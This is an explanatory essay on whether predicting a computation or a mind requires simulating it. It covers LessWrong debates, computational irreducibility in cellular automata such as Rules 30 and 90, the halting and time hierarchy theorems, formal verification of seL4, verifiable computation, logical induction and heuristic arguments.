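# Does predicting a system require an identical copy of it, and can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

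## What is the argument that knowing a computer's output means reproducing it?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step. An ordinary program started twice from the same conditions with the same input produces the same output, so the instructions, starting conditions and input determine the output before the machine begins. People may still be unable to say what that output will be. Programmers usually find out by running the program, and some writers on computing and artificial intelligence (AI) argue that no other method is reliable in general, and that learning what a computer will output therefore requires reproducing the computation.

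People often extend the argument to minds. If thinking is a kind of computation, then learning exactly what a mind will do means reproducing its thinking, so a mind that cannot do this for a far more capable one cannot predict it. People usually compare this to a simpler species being unable to predict humans. The argument bears on how far people could foresee the behaviour of machines more capable than themselves, and how well one person can know another.

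Here, the target is the system being predicted, and the predictor is the person, animal or program that predicts it.

### Exact, property and outcome prediction

Suppose a strong chess program is about to move against a weak amateur. An onlooker who correctly announces "knight to f5" beforehand has made an exact prediction, which gives a system's precise output for a given input in advance. "The move will be legal" is a property prediction, a true statement about a system's outputs that doesn't specify them. "The program will win" is an outcome prediction, which gives the result of a system's actions but not the actions themselves.

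These predictions differ a good deal in difficulty. Someone who has read the part of the program that generates legal moves can be confident that its moves will be legal, and someone who knows how strong the two players are can bet safely on the result, but neither can name the next move from that knowledge alone. The prediction "every move will be legal" also covers every position the program could be given, while "Knight to f5" covers only one. In that respect a property prediction is more ambitious, though it gives less detail about any one case.

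The obvious way to predict a system's behaviour exactly is to simulate it, which means carrying out its steps, or equivalent ones, on another system. A copy is a second system with the same program and internal state as the target. The state matters because a chess program, for example, may keep results it calculated on earlier moves. A fresh installation on another laptop would lack those results and might choose a different move.

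A predictor who wants to simulate the target therefore needs its program, its internal state, its input, and enough computing power to finish before the target does. A patient person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a chess program and get the correct answer, but too late for the game. A billion steps, which a laptop might get through in about a second, would take about 32 years at one step a second.

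### The premises

Jacob Cannell (2010), in *Dreams of AIXI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and in the comments beneath it, gave an unusually direct statement of the part of the argument that deals with computers. With the extension to minds added, the whole runs as follows:

1. No general method yields a program's output more cheaply than running the program.
2. Running the program amounts to making a copy of it.
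3. A mind is a program in the relevant sense.
4. A less capable mind cannot run a more capable one.
5. So a less capable mind cannot predict a more capable one.

Premises 1 and 2 are about computation in general, including ordinary programs such as payroll software, while premises 3 and 4 are about minds. Whether the first two are true doesn't depend on whether minds exist.

Premise 1 rules out only a "general" shortcut, meaning a single method that finds every program's output faster than running the program. A particular program may still have a shortcut of its own. Some processes have none, and theorists call these computationally irreducible. The LessWrong post *models of society are built on models of agents* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell fills or empties according to how many of its neighbours are full. To get from premise 1 to a conclusion about minds,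 one must also assume that minds are computationally irreducible, at least in the respects that matter.

Cannell supported premise 2 with the example of a desktop computer. Predicting what it will display doesn't require tracking its molecules. The best possible simulation is an equivalent program with all the same data and software, which he argued is a copy of the software. He expected the same to be true of brains once people understood their algorithms. Elsewhere in the thread, he held that perfect knowledge of a physical system requires a computer with at least as much mass as the system, but that requirement applies to knowing the physics in full detail. By his account, simulating the software takes vastly fewer resources.

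"Copy" is slightly imprecise here, because one program can be equivalent to another without being identical to it. A programmer could rewrite a chess program in another language, organise the work differently, and still get the same moves. The conclusion about greater minds does not depend on premise 2. If no method of prediction takes less computation than running the target, and the predictor cannot run it, then the predictor cannot predict the target, whether or not running counts as copying. Premise 2 matters for the separate question of what a successful simulation of a person would be. Cannell was commenting on *Nonperson Predicates*, an earlier LessWrong post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a test that would keep an AI from accidentally creating people inside its own predictions.

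Cannell defended premise 3 by comparing a mind to *Hamlet*, which is the words of the play and not the ink or the pages. He estimated that the pattern that makes up a human mind takes very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bits, stored in the junctions between brain cells. One commenter objected that simulating consciousness does not create consciousness. That may be so, but an unconscious simulation would predict just as well if it gave the right answers. Another commenter raised a more serious problem for prediction. He suspected that part of a person's consciousness lies outside the brain, in the spine and the rest of the body. If that also holds for what drives a person's behaviour, a predictor has to capture more than any brain scan could record.

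Premise 4 is probably the weakest of the four, though it looks the safest. Capability is how well a system achieves goals in a domain, which differs from computing power. A person who barely knows the rules of chess can use a phone to run a program that beats grandmasters. A predictor can run a target if it has enough time, enough memory and access to the program, and a less capable mind can have all three if it has machines to help it. The premise is much more plausible for a mind that has to do all the computing itself.

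The conclusion also uses the broad word "predict", while the four premises concern only a program's exact output. Even if the premises all hold, they show only that a less capable mind cannot make exact predictions of a more capable one. Ruling out property and outcome predictions would require a separate argument.

### Cannell and Hollerith

An exchange of comments under *Dreams of AIXI* shows how easily people confuse the different kinds of prediction. The post is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI searches through possible programs for those that reproduce its observations, and gives more weight to shorter ones. Cannell took the model to show that intelligence is fundamentally simulation. He concluded that very powerful intelligences will simulate whole worlds in detail, and that we probably live in one of those simulations. He was writing about greater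 minds that simulate lesser ones, the reverse of the case in premise 4.

Richard Hollerith, who posts as rhollerith, objected to the claim that one can fully know what a program will do only by simulating it. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would almost never need to know this. The owner of a chess program cares that it does not keep making illegal moves and that it wins or draws as often as possible. A bank cares that its software blocks unauthorised transactions, records each transaction and never creates or destroys money. Hollerith held that a skilled enough programmer can prove that a program has these few properties without running anything. He allowed that human programmers do rely on tests and simulations, and thought it about 90% likely that they would go on doing so for as long as civilisation depends on human designers. He thought a superintelligence, a mind far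 beyond the human level, would have better techniques.

Cannell replied that this was not true even of present engineering. Designers of a graphics chip with three billion transistors simulate it in detail before building it, and programmers in the end have to run their programs.

As a demonstration, Hollerith then wrote a few lines of Scheme, a programming language, that add up a list of numbers. He said he had never run them and offered $10 to anyone who found an input on which the program failed to stop or failed to give the sum. If the list is empty, the program returns 0. Otherwise, it returns the first number plus the sum of the rest. Each step shortens the list by one item, so the program must eventually stop.

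Another user, wnoise, found an input that broke it. Scheme permits circular lists, in which the last item leads back to the first, so the list never gets any shorter. Hollerith conceded the point and restricted his claim to Scheme without circular lists. He had relied on an assumption he hadn't noticed, and anyone who is sure of an untested program could make the same mistake. But he also pointed out, correctly, that wnoise had found the flaw by thinking about the program, without running it. Running a program doesn't guarantee certainty either, because, as another commenter noted, one usually cannot test every possible input.

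Hollerith was sure of a property of the program, namely that its output will equal the total for any ordinary list. This does not tell him the output for a given list of a thousand numbers, which he would still have to get by adding them up or by some other calculation. Cannell had that kind of specific output in mind, and complained that Hollerith was talking past him. He said he meant one program on one input, such as a model of an aircraft flying at 20,000 feet, while proofs of correctness deal with a large set of inputs or all of them. He added that the broader task necessarily takes more work. This is true if the goal is the full output for every input, but it can be false for a property. For the list program, a few lines of reasoning cover infinitely many lists, while running the program covers them one at a time.

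Cannell and Hollerith agreed on premise 1. Cannell wrote that no general program can predict the output of an arbitrary program while being simpler and faster than that program, and Hollerith accepted this. He denied only that it would lead to a future full of agents simulating one another. He expected agents to model the causes of each other's behaviour, which is enough to foresee the properties that matter.

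Cannell's best reply was that a perfect simulation of a rival would help him beat it. If he had one of an opponent's chess program, he could write a program to beat it with a few extra lines of code, presumably by trying moves against the simulation and keeping those that led to a win. If he had one of Hollerith, he could test millions of possible comments on it and post the one that changed Hollerith's mind. Exact prediction is clearly useful in these cases, and a list of properties would be a poor substitute. But it also takes a lot of computing power, because the predictor has to run the target many times while the target runs once. Cannell admitted that he had neither the simulation nor the computing power.

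Hollerith's argument also has a gap when applied to minds. He stressed that programmers choose, from all possible programs, ones they can understand, and so avoid the cases in which proof fails. But nobody chose the human brain for being easy to understand, so success with programs chosen that way is weak evidence of what a predictor can establish about systems that arose in other ways.

### Must a predictor represent what is inside the target?

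Four years later, a short LessWrong post, *prediction and capacity to represent* (sbenthall, 2014), argued that an agent is predictable only to the extent that it is observable and has an internal structure the predictor can know. The predictor must have collected data from the agent and be able to represent its structure. In sbenthall's view, people mostly can't represent each other's structure, and this is what makes them free. Available computers can model the insides of worms, however, and sbenthall ends by asking whether a powerful enough machine could come to know human insides in the same way. Premise 4 can then be stated more precisely as the claim that a lesser mind can't predict a greater one because it has no room for a model of it.

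The first objection in the replies was that someone who knows nothing about how birds work inside can still predict the seasons in which they will migrate. sbenthall asked in return whether something external to the birds makes them migrate. Presumably nothing external is the whole cause, but the objection doesn't depend on this. The birds' internal structure may well cause the migration, but a villager who has watched the sky for a few autumns can still predict it without representing that structure. However, the villager can predict only a property of the flock's behaviour, not which bird will leave on which morning.

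Others in the thread disagreed about how much such outside knowledge can predict. Ilya Shpitser wrote that internal structure is a matter of causes, whereas prediction needs only a good statistical model of the observations. Richard Kennaway replied that this holds only for a predictor who never interacts with the agent. Anyone who intervenes, he argued, needs to know what the intervention will cause, and past observations made without it may not show that. A user called ChristianKl thought it was enough to model which inputs cause which outputs, without modeling the internals. Wes_W said that he could not build or repair a car engine, yet almost nothing his car did surprised him, apart from unusual faults that required someone who knew how the car worked inside. He admitted that the example may be unfair, because manufacturers design cars so that laypeople can use them. HalMorris brought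 up investors who trade on price patterns alone and do well until an exception they had not foreseen ruins the strategy.

These cases count against sbenthall's claim if it is meant to cover all prediction. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that knowing a system's insides matters most when the system meets conditions the predictor has never observed. The reply that sbenthall accepted outright came from a user called Dagon, who proposed dropping the contrast between inside and outside and asking how large a model has to be to predict correctly. A human being might be their own smallest perfect model, so that no simpler model could predict them perfectly. Or a human being might contain enough redundancy that a smaller model would behave in exactly the same way.

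## Can an output be computed with less work than running the program?

Many programs do far more work than their output requires. For example, a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, performs a million additions when n = 1,000,000. The formula n(n+1)/2, a shortcut for this particular program, gives the same total, 500,000,500,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

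### Rule 90

Some programs with much more complicated output have shortcuts too, including some cellular automata, the family of grids that includes the Game of Life. The simplest kind has a single row of black and white cells, and a rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule must give a result for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 such rules. Mathematicians call these the elementary cellular automata, number them from 0 to 255, and usually draw each new row beneath the last.

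Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. Suppose row 0 has a single black cell, at position 0. Row 1 then has black cells at −1 and 1, row 2 at −2 and 2, and row 3 at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Further down, the black cells form triangles inside larger triangles. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (Rowland, 2006) describes this as a pattern in which each part resembles the whole.

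The shortcut comes from replacing the colours with numbers. The starting cell holds 1, the other cells in its row hold 0, and every later cell holds the sum of the two numbers diagonally above it. A sum of two whole numbers is odd exactly when one of them is odd. This is Rule 90 with "odd" in place of "black", so a cell is black exactly when its number is odd.

That number is also the number of routes from the starting cell to the cell in question, where each move goes down one row and one place left or right. A route to position k in row t has t moves, with k more to the right than to the left, so (t+k)/2 of them go right. The number of routes is therefore the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+k)/2), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If t+k is odd, no route reaches the cell, so it is white.

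For position −984 in row 1000, (1000 − 984)/2 is 8, so the cell is black if C(1000, 8) is odd. This is a 20-digit number, but nobody has to work it out. It is the coefficient of x<sup>8</sup> in the expansion of (1+x)<sup>1000</sup>. If only odd and even matter, (1+x)<sup>2</sup> = 1 + 2x + x<sup>2</sup> is the same as 1 + x<sup>2</sup>, because the middle term is even. Repeated squaring turns (1+x)<sup>4</sup> into 1 + x<sup>4</sup>, (1+x)<sup>8</sup> into 1 + x<sup>8</sup>, and so on. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, the expansion has the same odd coefficients as

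(1+x<sup>512</sup>)(1+x<sup>256</sup>)(1+x<sup>128</sup>)(1+x<sup>64</sup>)(1+x<sup>32</sup>)(1+x<sup>8</sup>).

The term x<sup>8</sup> arises only once, from the last bracket, so C(1000, 8) is odd and the cell is black. In general, C(t, m) is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary form of m also appears in that of t. Position −992 gives m = 4, which is not one of the powers of two that add up to 1000, so that cell is white. The product has six brackets, so row 1000 has exactly 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 black cells.

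Direct simulation of the first thousand rows takes about a million cell updates, because the pattern can widen by two cells with every row. Skipping every cell that can't affect position −984 still leaves about 9,000 to compute. The shortcut compares two binary numbers of at most ten digits.

### Rule 30

The instructions for Rule 30 are hardly longer. At each step, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. From a single black cell, the centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a formula for the rest. The physicist Stephen Wolfram reported in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that 500,768 of the first million cells in the column are black. The sequence did not repeat within those million cells, but he knew of no proof that it never would.

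The Rule 90 shortcut works because that rule adds cells and keeps only whether the sum is odd or even. The "or" in Rule 30 doesn't add cells this way, since two black cells there have the same effect as one. This doesn't prove that Rule 30 has no other shortcut.

Some questions about Rule 30 are easy. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* repeats Wolfram's example that a cell outside the triangle the pattern can have reached must still be white. Wolfram also based a random-number generator for encryption on Rule 30, but the lack of a known formula for computing forwards did not protect it from someone reasoning backwards. *Insights Gained after a Decade of Cellular Automata-based Cryptography* (2024) describes how Meier and Staffelbach attacked the generator using known stretches of text and the rule's algebraic structure. A cell's next colour depends on its left neighbour in a very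 simple way, so someone who knows the history of a cell and of its right neighbour can work out the history of its left neighbour.

### Wolfram's definition

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if direct simulation or observation is the only way to find its behaviour. He reasoned that a shortcut requires a computer more sophisticated than the system it predicts, which is impossible if the system is as powerful as any computer. In *A New Kind of Science*, he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". "Almost" allows small savings, but he did not say how large they may be.

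Much of this was conjecture. In the 1985 paper, Wolfram treated irreducibility as established only for automata capable of universal computation, which can carry out any computation given the right starting row. He wrote that he "expected" most of the more random-looking automata to be irreducible. His later claim that nearly all systems without obviously simple behaviour are irreducible rests on his principle of computational equivalence, which is also a conjecture.

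Universality limits what a single method can do for all starting rows, but particular rows may still have shortcuts. Matthew Cook proved that the cellular automaton Rule 110 is universal, so a suitable starting row would make it add up the numbers from 1 to n. Someone who knew what the row was for could compute n(n+1)/2 instead of running the automaton.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram invited others to settle some of the open questions about the centre column. According to Silicon UK's report on the contest, he offered $10,000 for answering each of three questions: whether the column never becomes periodic, whether black and white cells occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps.

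The periodicity question was still open in September 2026, according to *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026). Erica Jen had shown decades earlier that, from any finite starting pattern, at most one column can become periodic, but nobody knows whether the centre column does. Condrey proves that no column can settle permanently on a single colour. The next case, a column that ends up alternating between two colours, remains open.

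Another paper from the same month, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), excludes some very simple shortcuts, though it doesn't answer any of the three questions either. A machine with two internal states can do the Rule 90 test by reading the binary digits of t and m side by side and changing state if m has a 1 where t has a 0. For the centre column of Rule 30, any such machine that reads the row number from its last binary digit to its first would need at least 8,191 states. The result doesn't rule out larger machines or other kinds of shortcuts.

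The question about effort also leaves room for a large shortcut, even if the centre cell is proved to need at least n steps. Such a proof would rule out anything as quick as the Rule 90 test, but not a method that took n steps. Simulating Rule 30 down to row n takes on the order of n<sup>2</sup> cell updates, so at row 1,000,000 that method would replace about a trillion updates with a million steps.

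### A program that does the opposite

Computer scientists have much firmer results about all programs taken together, and these go back to one construction. Suppose a program P is meant to predict whether any given program will output "yes" or "no". A sceptic writes a program D that runs P on D itself and then outputs the opposite of P's prediction. P is therefore wrong about D, unless P never finishes and so makes no prediction. Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction because, in a table with programs down the side and inputs along the top, it changes the entries on the diagonal, where each program is given its own text as input.

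Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936. Its best-known result is the undecidability of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could answer this correctly for any program and input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever. If H outputs "never stops", D stops at once. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

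Simulation also fails to settle whether every program halts. Running a program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but a program that is still running might halt at the next step. The halting problem is therefore poor support for the idea that running a program is the only reliable way to learn about it.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It is closer to the question of shortcuts because it concerns how long programs that do stop need to run. The proof adds a time limit to the construction. D takes the n-character text of a program p and runs p on that text for at most n<sup>2</sup> steps. If p stops within that limit and outputs "yes", D outputs "no". Otherwise, D outputs "yes".

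Suppose there is a shortcut for D, a program Q that always gives D's output in at most n<sup>2</sup> steps. When both programs are given the text of Q, D has enough time to run Q to the end and output the opposite, so Q fails to predict D. (The full proof also allows for constant factors by padding the text of short programs until n is large enough.) D takes somewhat more than n<sup>2</sup> steps because it has to interpret another program's instructions and count the steps, but the extra work is small. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses a version of the theorem which shows that a computer can solve some problems in on the order of n<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> n steps but not in n<sup>2</sup>.

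From this they derive a result very close to premise 1. A universal machine, which runs any program it is given, can't be sped up on every program by more than a factor of about log<sup>2</sup> n. A general predictor substantially faster than this limit allows would speed up every program, including those the theorem shows have no faster version. Cannell and Hollerith were right to agree that no general shortcut exists, as long as "no shortcut" allows modest savings.

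However, a predictor that is allowed a little more time than D can run D and see its output. D also works only against predictors it can run, and many systems that people want to predict have no access to their predictor and no tendency to do the opposite of what it predicts.

### What the theorems leave open

These results rule out a shortcut that works for every program, and any shortcut for programs built to resist them, such as D. They don't establish whether Rule 30, a human brain or a chess program has one.

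Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) points out in *Setting the Demons Loose* (*Philosophy of Science*) that although no single predictor can solve the halting problem for every program, many predictors can each give correct answers for a broad class of programs. For instance, a checker could correctly report that every program without loops or other repetition will stop, and there are infinitely many such programs. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to almost any question about what programs do, and Shane Legg's theorem about predicting sequences are limited in the same way, since both also concern methods that must work in every case.

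Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for producing one fixed answer is a program that simply prints it. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know the answer, but because such a program exists for any single output, a claim of irreducibility has to cover a whole series of outputs, such as the nth row for every n.

Zwirn and Delahaye wanted to define what it means to have to go through every step. They allow the predictor to approximate the target's states, because requiring exactly the same states would be too strict. A program could keep a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one. It would take no shortcut, even though it never held the target's actual rows along the way. One computation approximates another if it produces, in order, a piece of data for every earlier step from which a short extra calculation gives the target's true state. A process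 is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state has to follow the target's path in this approximate sense. They prove that no program can compute the nth state of an irreducible process substantially faster than the most efficient simulation.

The definition makes the question precise, but the question remains open for familiar examples such as Rules 30 and 110. Zwirn and Delahaye sorted elementary automata by how long they take to simulate and how quickly the nth row can be computed directly. For Rule 90, simulation takes on the order of n<sup>2</sup> steps and direct computation takes on the order of n. For Rules 30 and 110, they could give only the simulation time, also on the order of n<sup>2</sup>, and they asked whether any elementary automaton lacks a quicker method. Twelve years later, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still listed a rigorous proof that Rule 110 is irreducible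 as future work. Physicists who call Rule 110 "proven" irreducible use a looser definition that requires only universality.

### Giving up some of the detail

A predictor may not need to track every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which discards information. They then looked for a second automaton that would correctly update the coarse cells. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then coarsening the result had to give exactly the same row as coarsening the starting row and then running the second automaton.

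They found such a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. Their best example is Rule 146, which produces an apparently random pattern. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A run of 30 black cells, ten blocks wide, therefore loses a block at each end every three steps, and no all-black block is left after 15 steps. The prediction takes almost no work, but it leaves out the finer structure, which is most of what Rule 146 produces.

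The loss was much worse for Rule 110, the one elementary automaton that they considered proven irreducible. They found that the five-cell sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear in its starting row but never afterwards. If a coarse cell is black only for this sequence, every coarse cell turns white after one step and stays white, which is Rule 0. The prediction is exact, but it contains only the fact that this sequence never comes back. They also found versions of Rule 110 that kept far more information but saved little. With blocks of eleven cells, they could drop only 463 of the 2,048 possible block states.

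The figure of 240 can also be misleading because it includes many automata that were already easy to predict. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost all automata have a coarse version at a large enough scale. That would probably include Rule 30, but a coarse version may be too trivial to be useful.

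Tabatabaei Ghomi used this work and the mathematics of running times to argue more broadly that irreducibility rules out prediction only if the predictor must cover all cases, look infinitely far ahead or be infinitely precise. Even the best scientific predictions never meet these standards, so an irreducible process may still be predictable in the ordinary sense. For example, a weather forecast can be useful without being certain or giving the position of every raindrop.

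His argument about time concerns what "faster" means. Theorists compare programs by how their running times grow, so a program that is faster in the long run can still be slower on small cases. He gives the example of counting bacteria that double with every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 additions for n generations, while one that doubles the total needs only n doublings. But if the doubling program does enough needless work in each generation, it is slower than one-at-a-time addition for up to about ten generations.

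He is right that irreducibility doesn't imply unpredictability in general, since a system's properties may be predictable even when its exact state is not. But he goes too far when he writes that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no such view for Rule 30, and the only simple one they reported for Rule 110 gives almost no information. The argument about time also does little to help someone who wants the millionth row of an irreducible automaton, because a million steps may be more than enough for the growth of the running time to determine whether a shortcut saves work. A coarse prediction is good enough only if it keeps the detail that the predictor needs.

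### As much work, but not a copy

If Rule 30 is irreducible, computing an exact row takes about as much work as running the automaton, but it doesn't require a copy of the automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld allow for this in their longer paper, where they describe the choice as running the system or performing "a computation of equivalent complexity".

Different programs can produce the same rows of Rule 30. Wolfram's own code stores a whole row as one large binary number and computes the next row with a few operations on that number, without visiting the cells one by one. Another program could run Rule 86, the mirror image of Rule 30, and reverse every row. Both programs hold different data while running than one that updates Rule 30 cell by cell. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, a predictor must do equal work and also pass through an approximation of every earlier state, but it can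 store those states in another form.

The number of steps also depends on the machine's design. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a text of n characters reads the same in both directions. A Turing machine, the simplified computer that theorists use in proofs, needs on the order of n<sup>2</sup> steps if it has one tape to write on, but only on the order of n if it has two. They also cite a theorem that redesigning a machine can cut the number of steps by almost any constant factor, roughly by having it do more in each step.

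A faster computer can predict a slower one's output without a shortcut, by doing the same work in less time. A laptop could compute row 1000 of Rule 30 while someone colouring in the squares by hand was still on the second row.

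## What can be known about a program without running it?

As Hollerith argued, people often need to know only a few properties of a program, not its exact output. They may be able to establish these properties even if there is no shortcut to computing the output.

### Proofs about programs

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly tell the two groups apart in every case. For example, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it sorts every list. The theorem doesn't cover the length of a program's text, which a checker can find by counting the characters.

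To see why, suppose a checker S could always tell whether a program sorts every list. For any program p and input x, we can write a program q that takes a list, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the list by a standard method. If p stops on x, q sorts every list, but if p never stops, q never reaches the sorting. We could therefore use S's answer about q to determine whether p stops on x. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Much the same construction works for other properties, with something else in place of the sorting.

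Like the halting result, Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must work in every case. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can avoid ever being wrong. A programmer who writes a program and its proof together has only one program to reason about, and can rewrite any part that makes the proof difficult. Hollerith was in this position with his lines of Scheme, but he overlooked circular lists because he had reasoned informally. In formal verification, people write the proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step, which forces them to state assumptions like the one he missed.

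One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs run. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) reported a proof covering about 8,700 lines of the programming language C. They specified what the kernel may do in response to each request, then proved that the C code never does anything else. The kernel therefore never crashes, never reads memory through an invalid address, and finishes handling every request.

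The proof assumed that the hardware, about 600 lines of low-level assembly code, the start-up code, and the compiler that turns C into machine instructions all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by comparing the machine instructions with the C code. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Testing had found 16 defects before the main proof work on the C code began, and that work found another 144.

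Even this proof doesn't give an exact prediction. The specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, so someone who knows only the specification can't predict which one will run next. Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel to be provable and avoided features of C that make proofs harder. The kernel is therefore no better than Hollerith's examples as evidence about systems that weren't designed that way.

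### Checking an output that someone else computed

Someone who needs a program's exact output may be able to let another person run it, then check the answer themselves. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the schoolbook method of multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Suppose the other person supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals AB. The checker chooses a random list r of a thousand zeros and ones, calculates A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so the three products Br, A(Br) and Cr take three million.

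If C is correct, the two results always agree. If C is wrong, AB and C differ somewhere, say in row i and column j. Changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row i, so they can agree there for at most one of the two values. The check therefore catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Twenty checks with fresh random lists take 60 million multiplications and have less than a one in a million chance of missing an error.

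In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended the idea to a broad class of programs, roughly those whose work can be split into many parts that run at the same time. The checker asks a series of random questions about the computation, and someone with the wrong output is very unlikely to answer them all consistently. The checker's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. Later systems condense the exchange into a short proof that anyone can check, but producing the proof usually takes many times more work than running the program.

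Verifiable computation lets someone confirm a program's output without being able to compute it themselves. A person with a phone can be practically certain of a result that took a data centre a week to compute. But somebody still had to run the program, so this doesn't contradict the claim that no general shortcut exists. The result counts as a prediction only if that run finishes before the system being predicted does.

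### Probabilities for answers nobody has computed

Most people would give a probability of about 10% that some very distant digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically and 0 to everything that logic rules out, and the digit follows logically from the definition of π. The same applies to the output of a program that nobody has run, since the program and its input determine it.

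In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) described how a reasoner with limited computing power could have sensible probabilities for such questions. They imagined a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Each day, a separate process adds some newly proven claims to a public list. The traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell, each in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

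A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. To judge this, Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares under every combination of truths and falsehoods that the proofs so far have not ruled out. They call a market a logical inductor if no trader of the permitted kind can exploit it.

Suppose the market keeps offering shares in claims that particular distant digits of π are 7, and prices each share at 20 cents. A trader could sell these shares. If a tenth of the digits are 7, the trader pays out 10 cents a share on average and gains 10 cents. It can limit its losses by waiting for earlier bets to settle before making new ones, while its gains keep growing. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 20 cents forever. The price settles towards 10 cents if no quick calculation can pick out the 7s better than chance. If one could,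 another trader could use it to profit from a constant price of 10 cents.

Prices can also become accurate before the proofs appear. Suppose a fast program produces one claim a day, and all the claims are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each claim on the day it appears approaches $1 as the days go by, even if the proofs are so long that they reach the public list much later. In this sense, a logical inductor learns to predict the results of certain computations long before anyone finishes them.

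"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm for running such a market. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the rules require a trader's purchases to change smoothly as prices change. The search is far too slow to be practical, since it tries possible prices and possible combinations of truths by brute force. The guarantees also concern only the long run, so the prices may be badly wrong on any particular day. Logical induction is therefore useful mainly as a standard for good guesses about unfinished computations.

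### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often make such guesses by treating quantities as unrelated when they know of no connection between them. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists several examples. Erdős and Ulam used this reasoning in 1971 to argue that Fermat's last theorem was probably true, more than 20 years before anyone proved it. Cornu and Hilhorst (2019) used it to estimate how often certain patterns occur in the Game of Life.

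Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, tried to turn this habit into a precise method in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone points out a connection it left out.

Suppose a program sounds an alarm only when 30 conditions all hold, and each condition holds for half of all inputs. If the conditions are independent, the alarm sounds for one input in 2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a billion. Someone can calculate this without running the program if its text makes clear how often each condition holds. Someone who instead tried random inputs would need about a billion runs to expect one alarm, and would still have about a 37% chance of seeing none.

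The estimate can fail badly if the conditions are connected. If all 30 require the same input bit to be 1, the alarm sounds for half of all inputs, more than 500 million times the estimated rate. If one condition requires a bit to be 1 and another requires it to be 0, the alarm never sounds.

Checking the conditions two at a time can miss the connection between them. Let a and b be random bits, and take three conditions: a is 1, b is 1, and a and b differ. Each holds half the time, and any two are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives 1/8 for all three. But if a and b are both 1, they don't differ, so the true probability is 0.

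Statisticians measure such connections with numbers called cumulants. A first-order cumulant is an average. Second-order cumulants measure how much a quantity varies and how pairs of quantities vary together. Third-order cumulants measure how three quantities vary together in ways that can't be seen from the pairs. If we write 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that fails, the second-order cumulants between different conditions in this example are all zero, while the third-order cumulant of the three is −1/8. Adding it to the original estimate of 1/8 gives the correct answer, 0.

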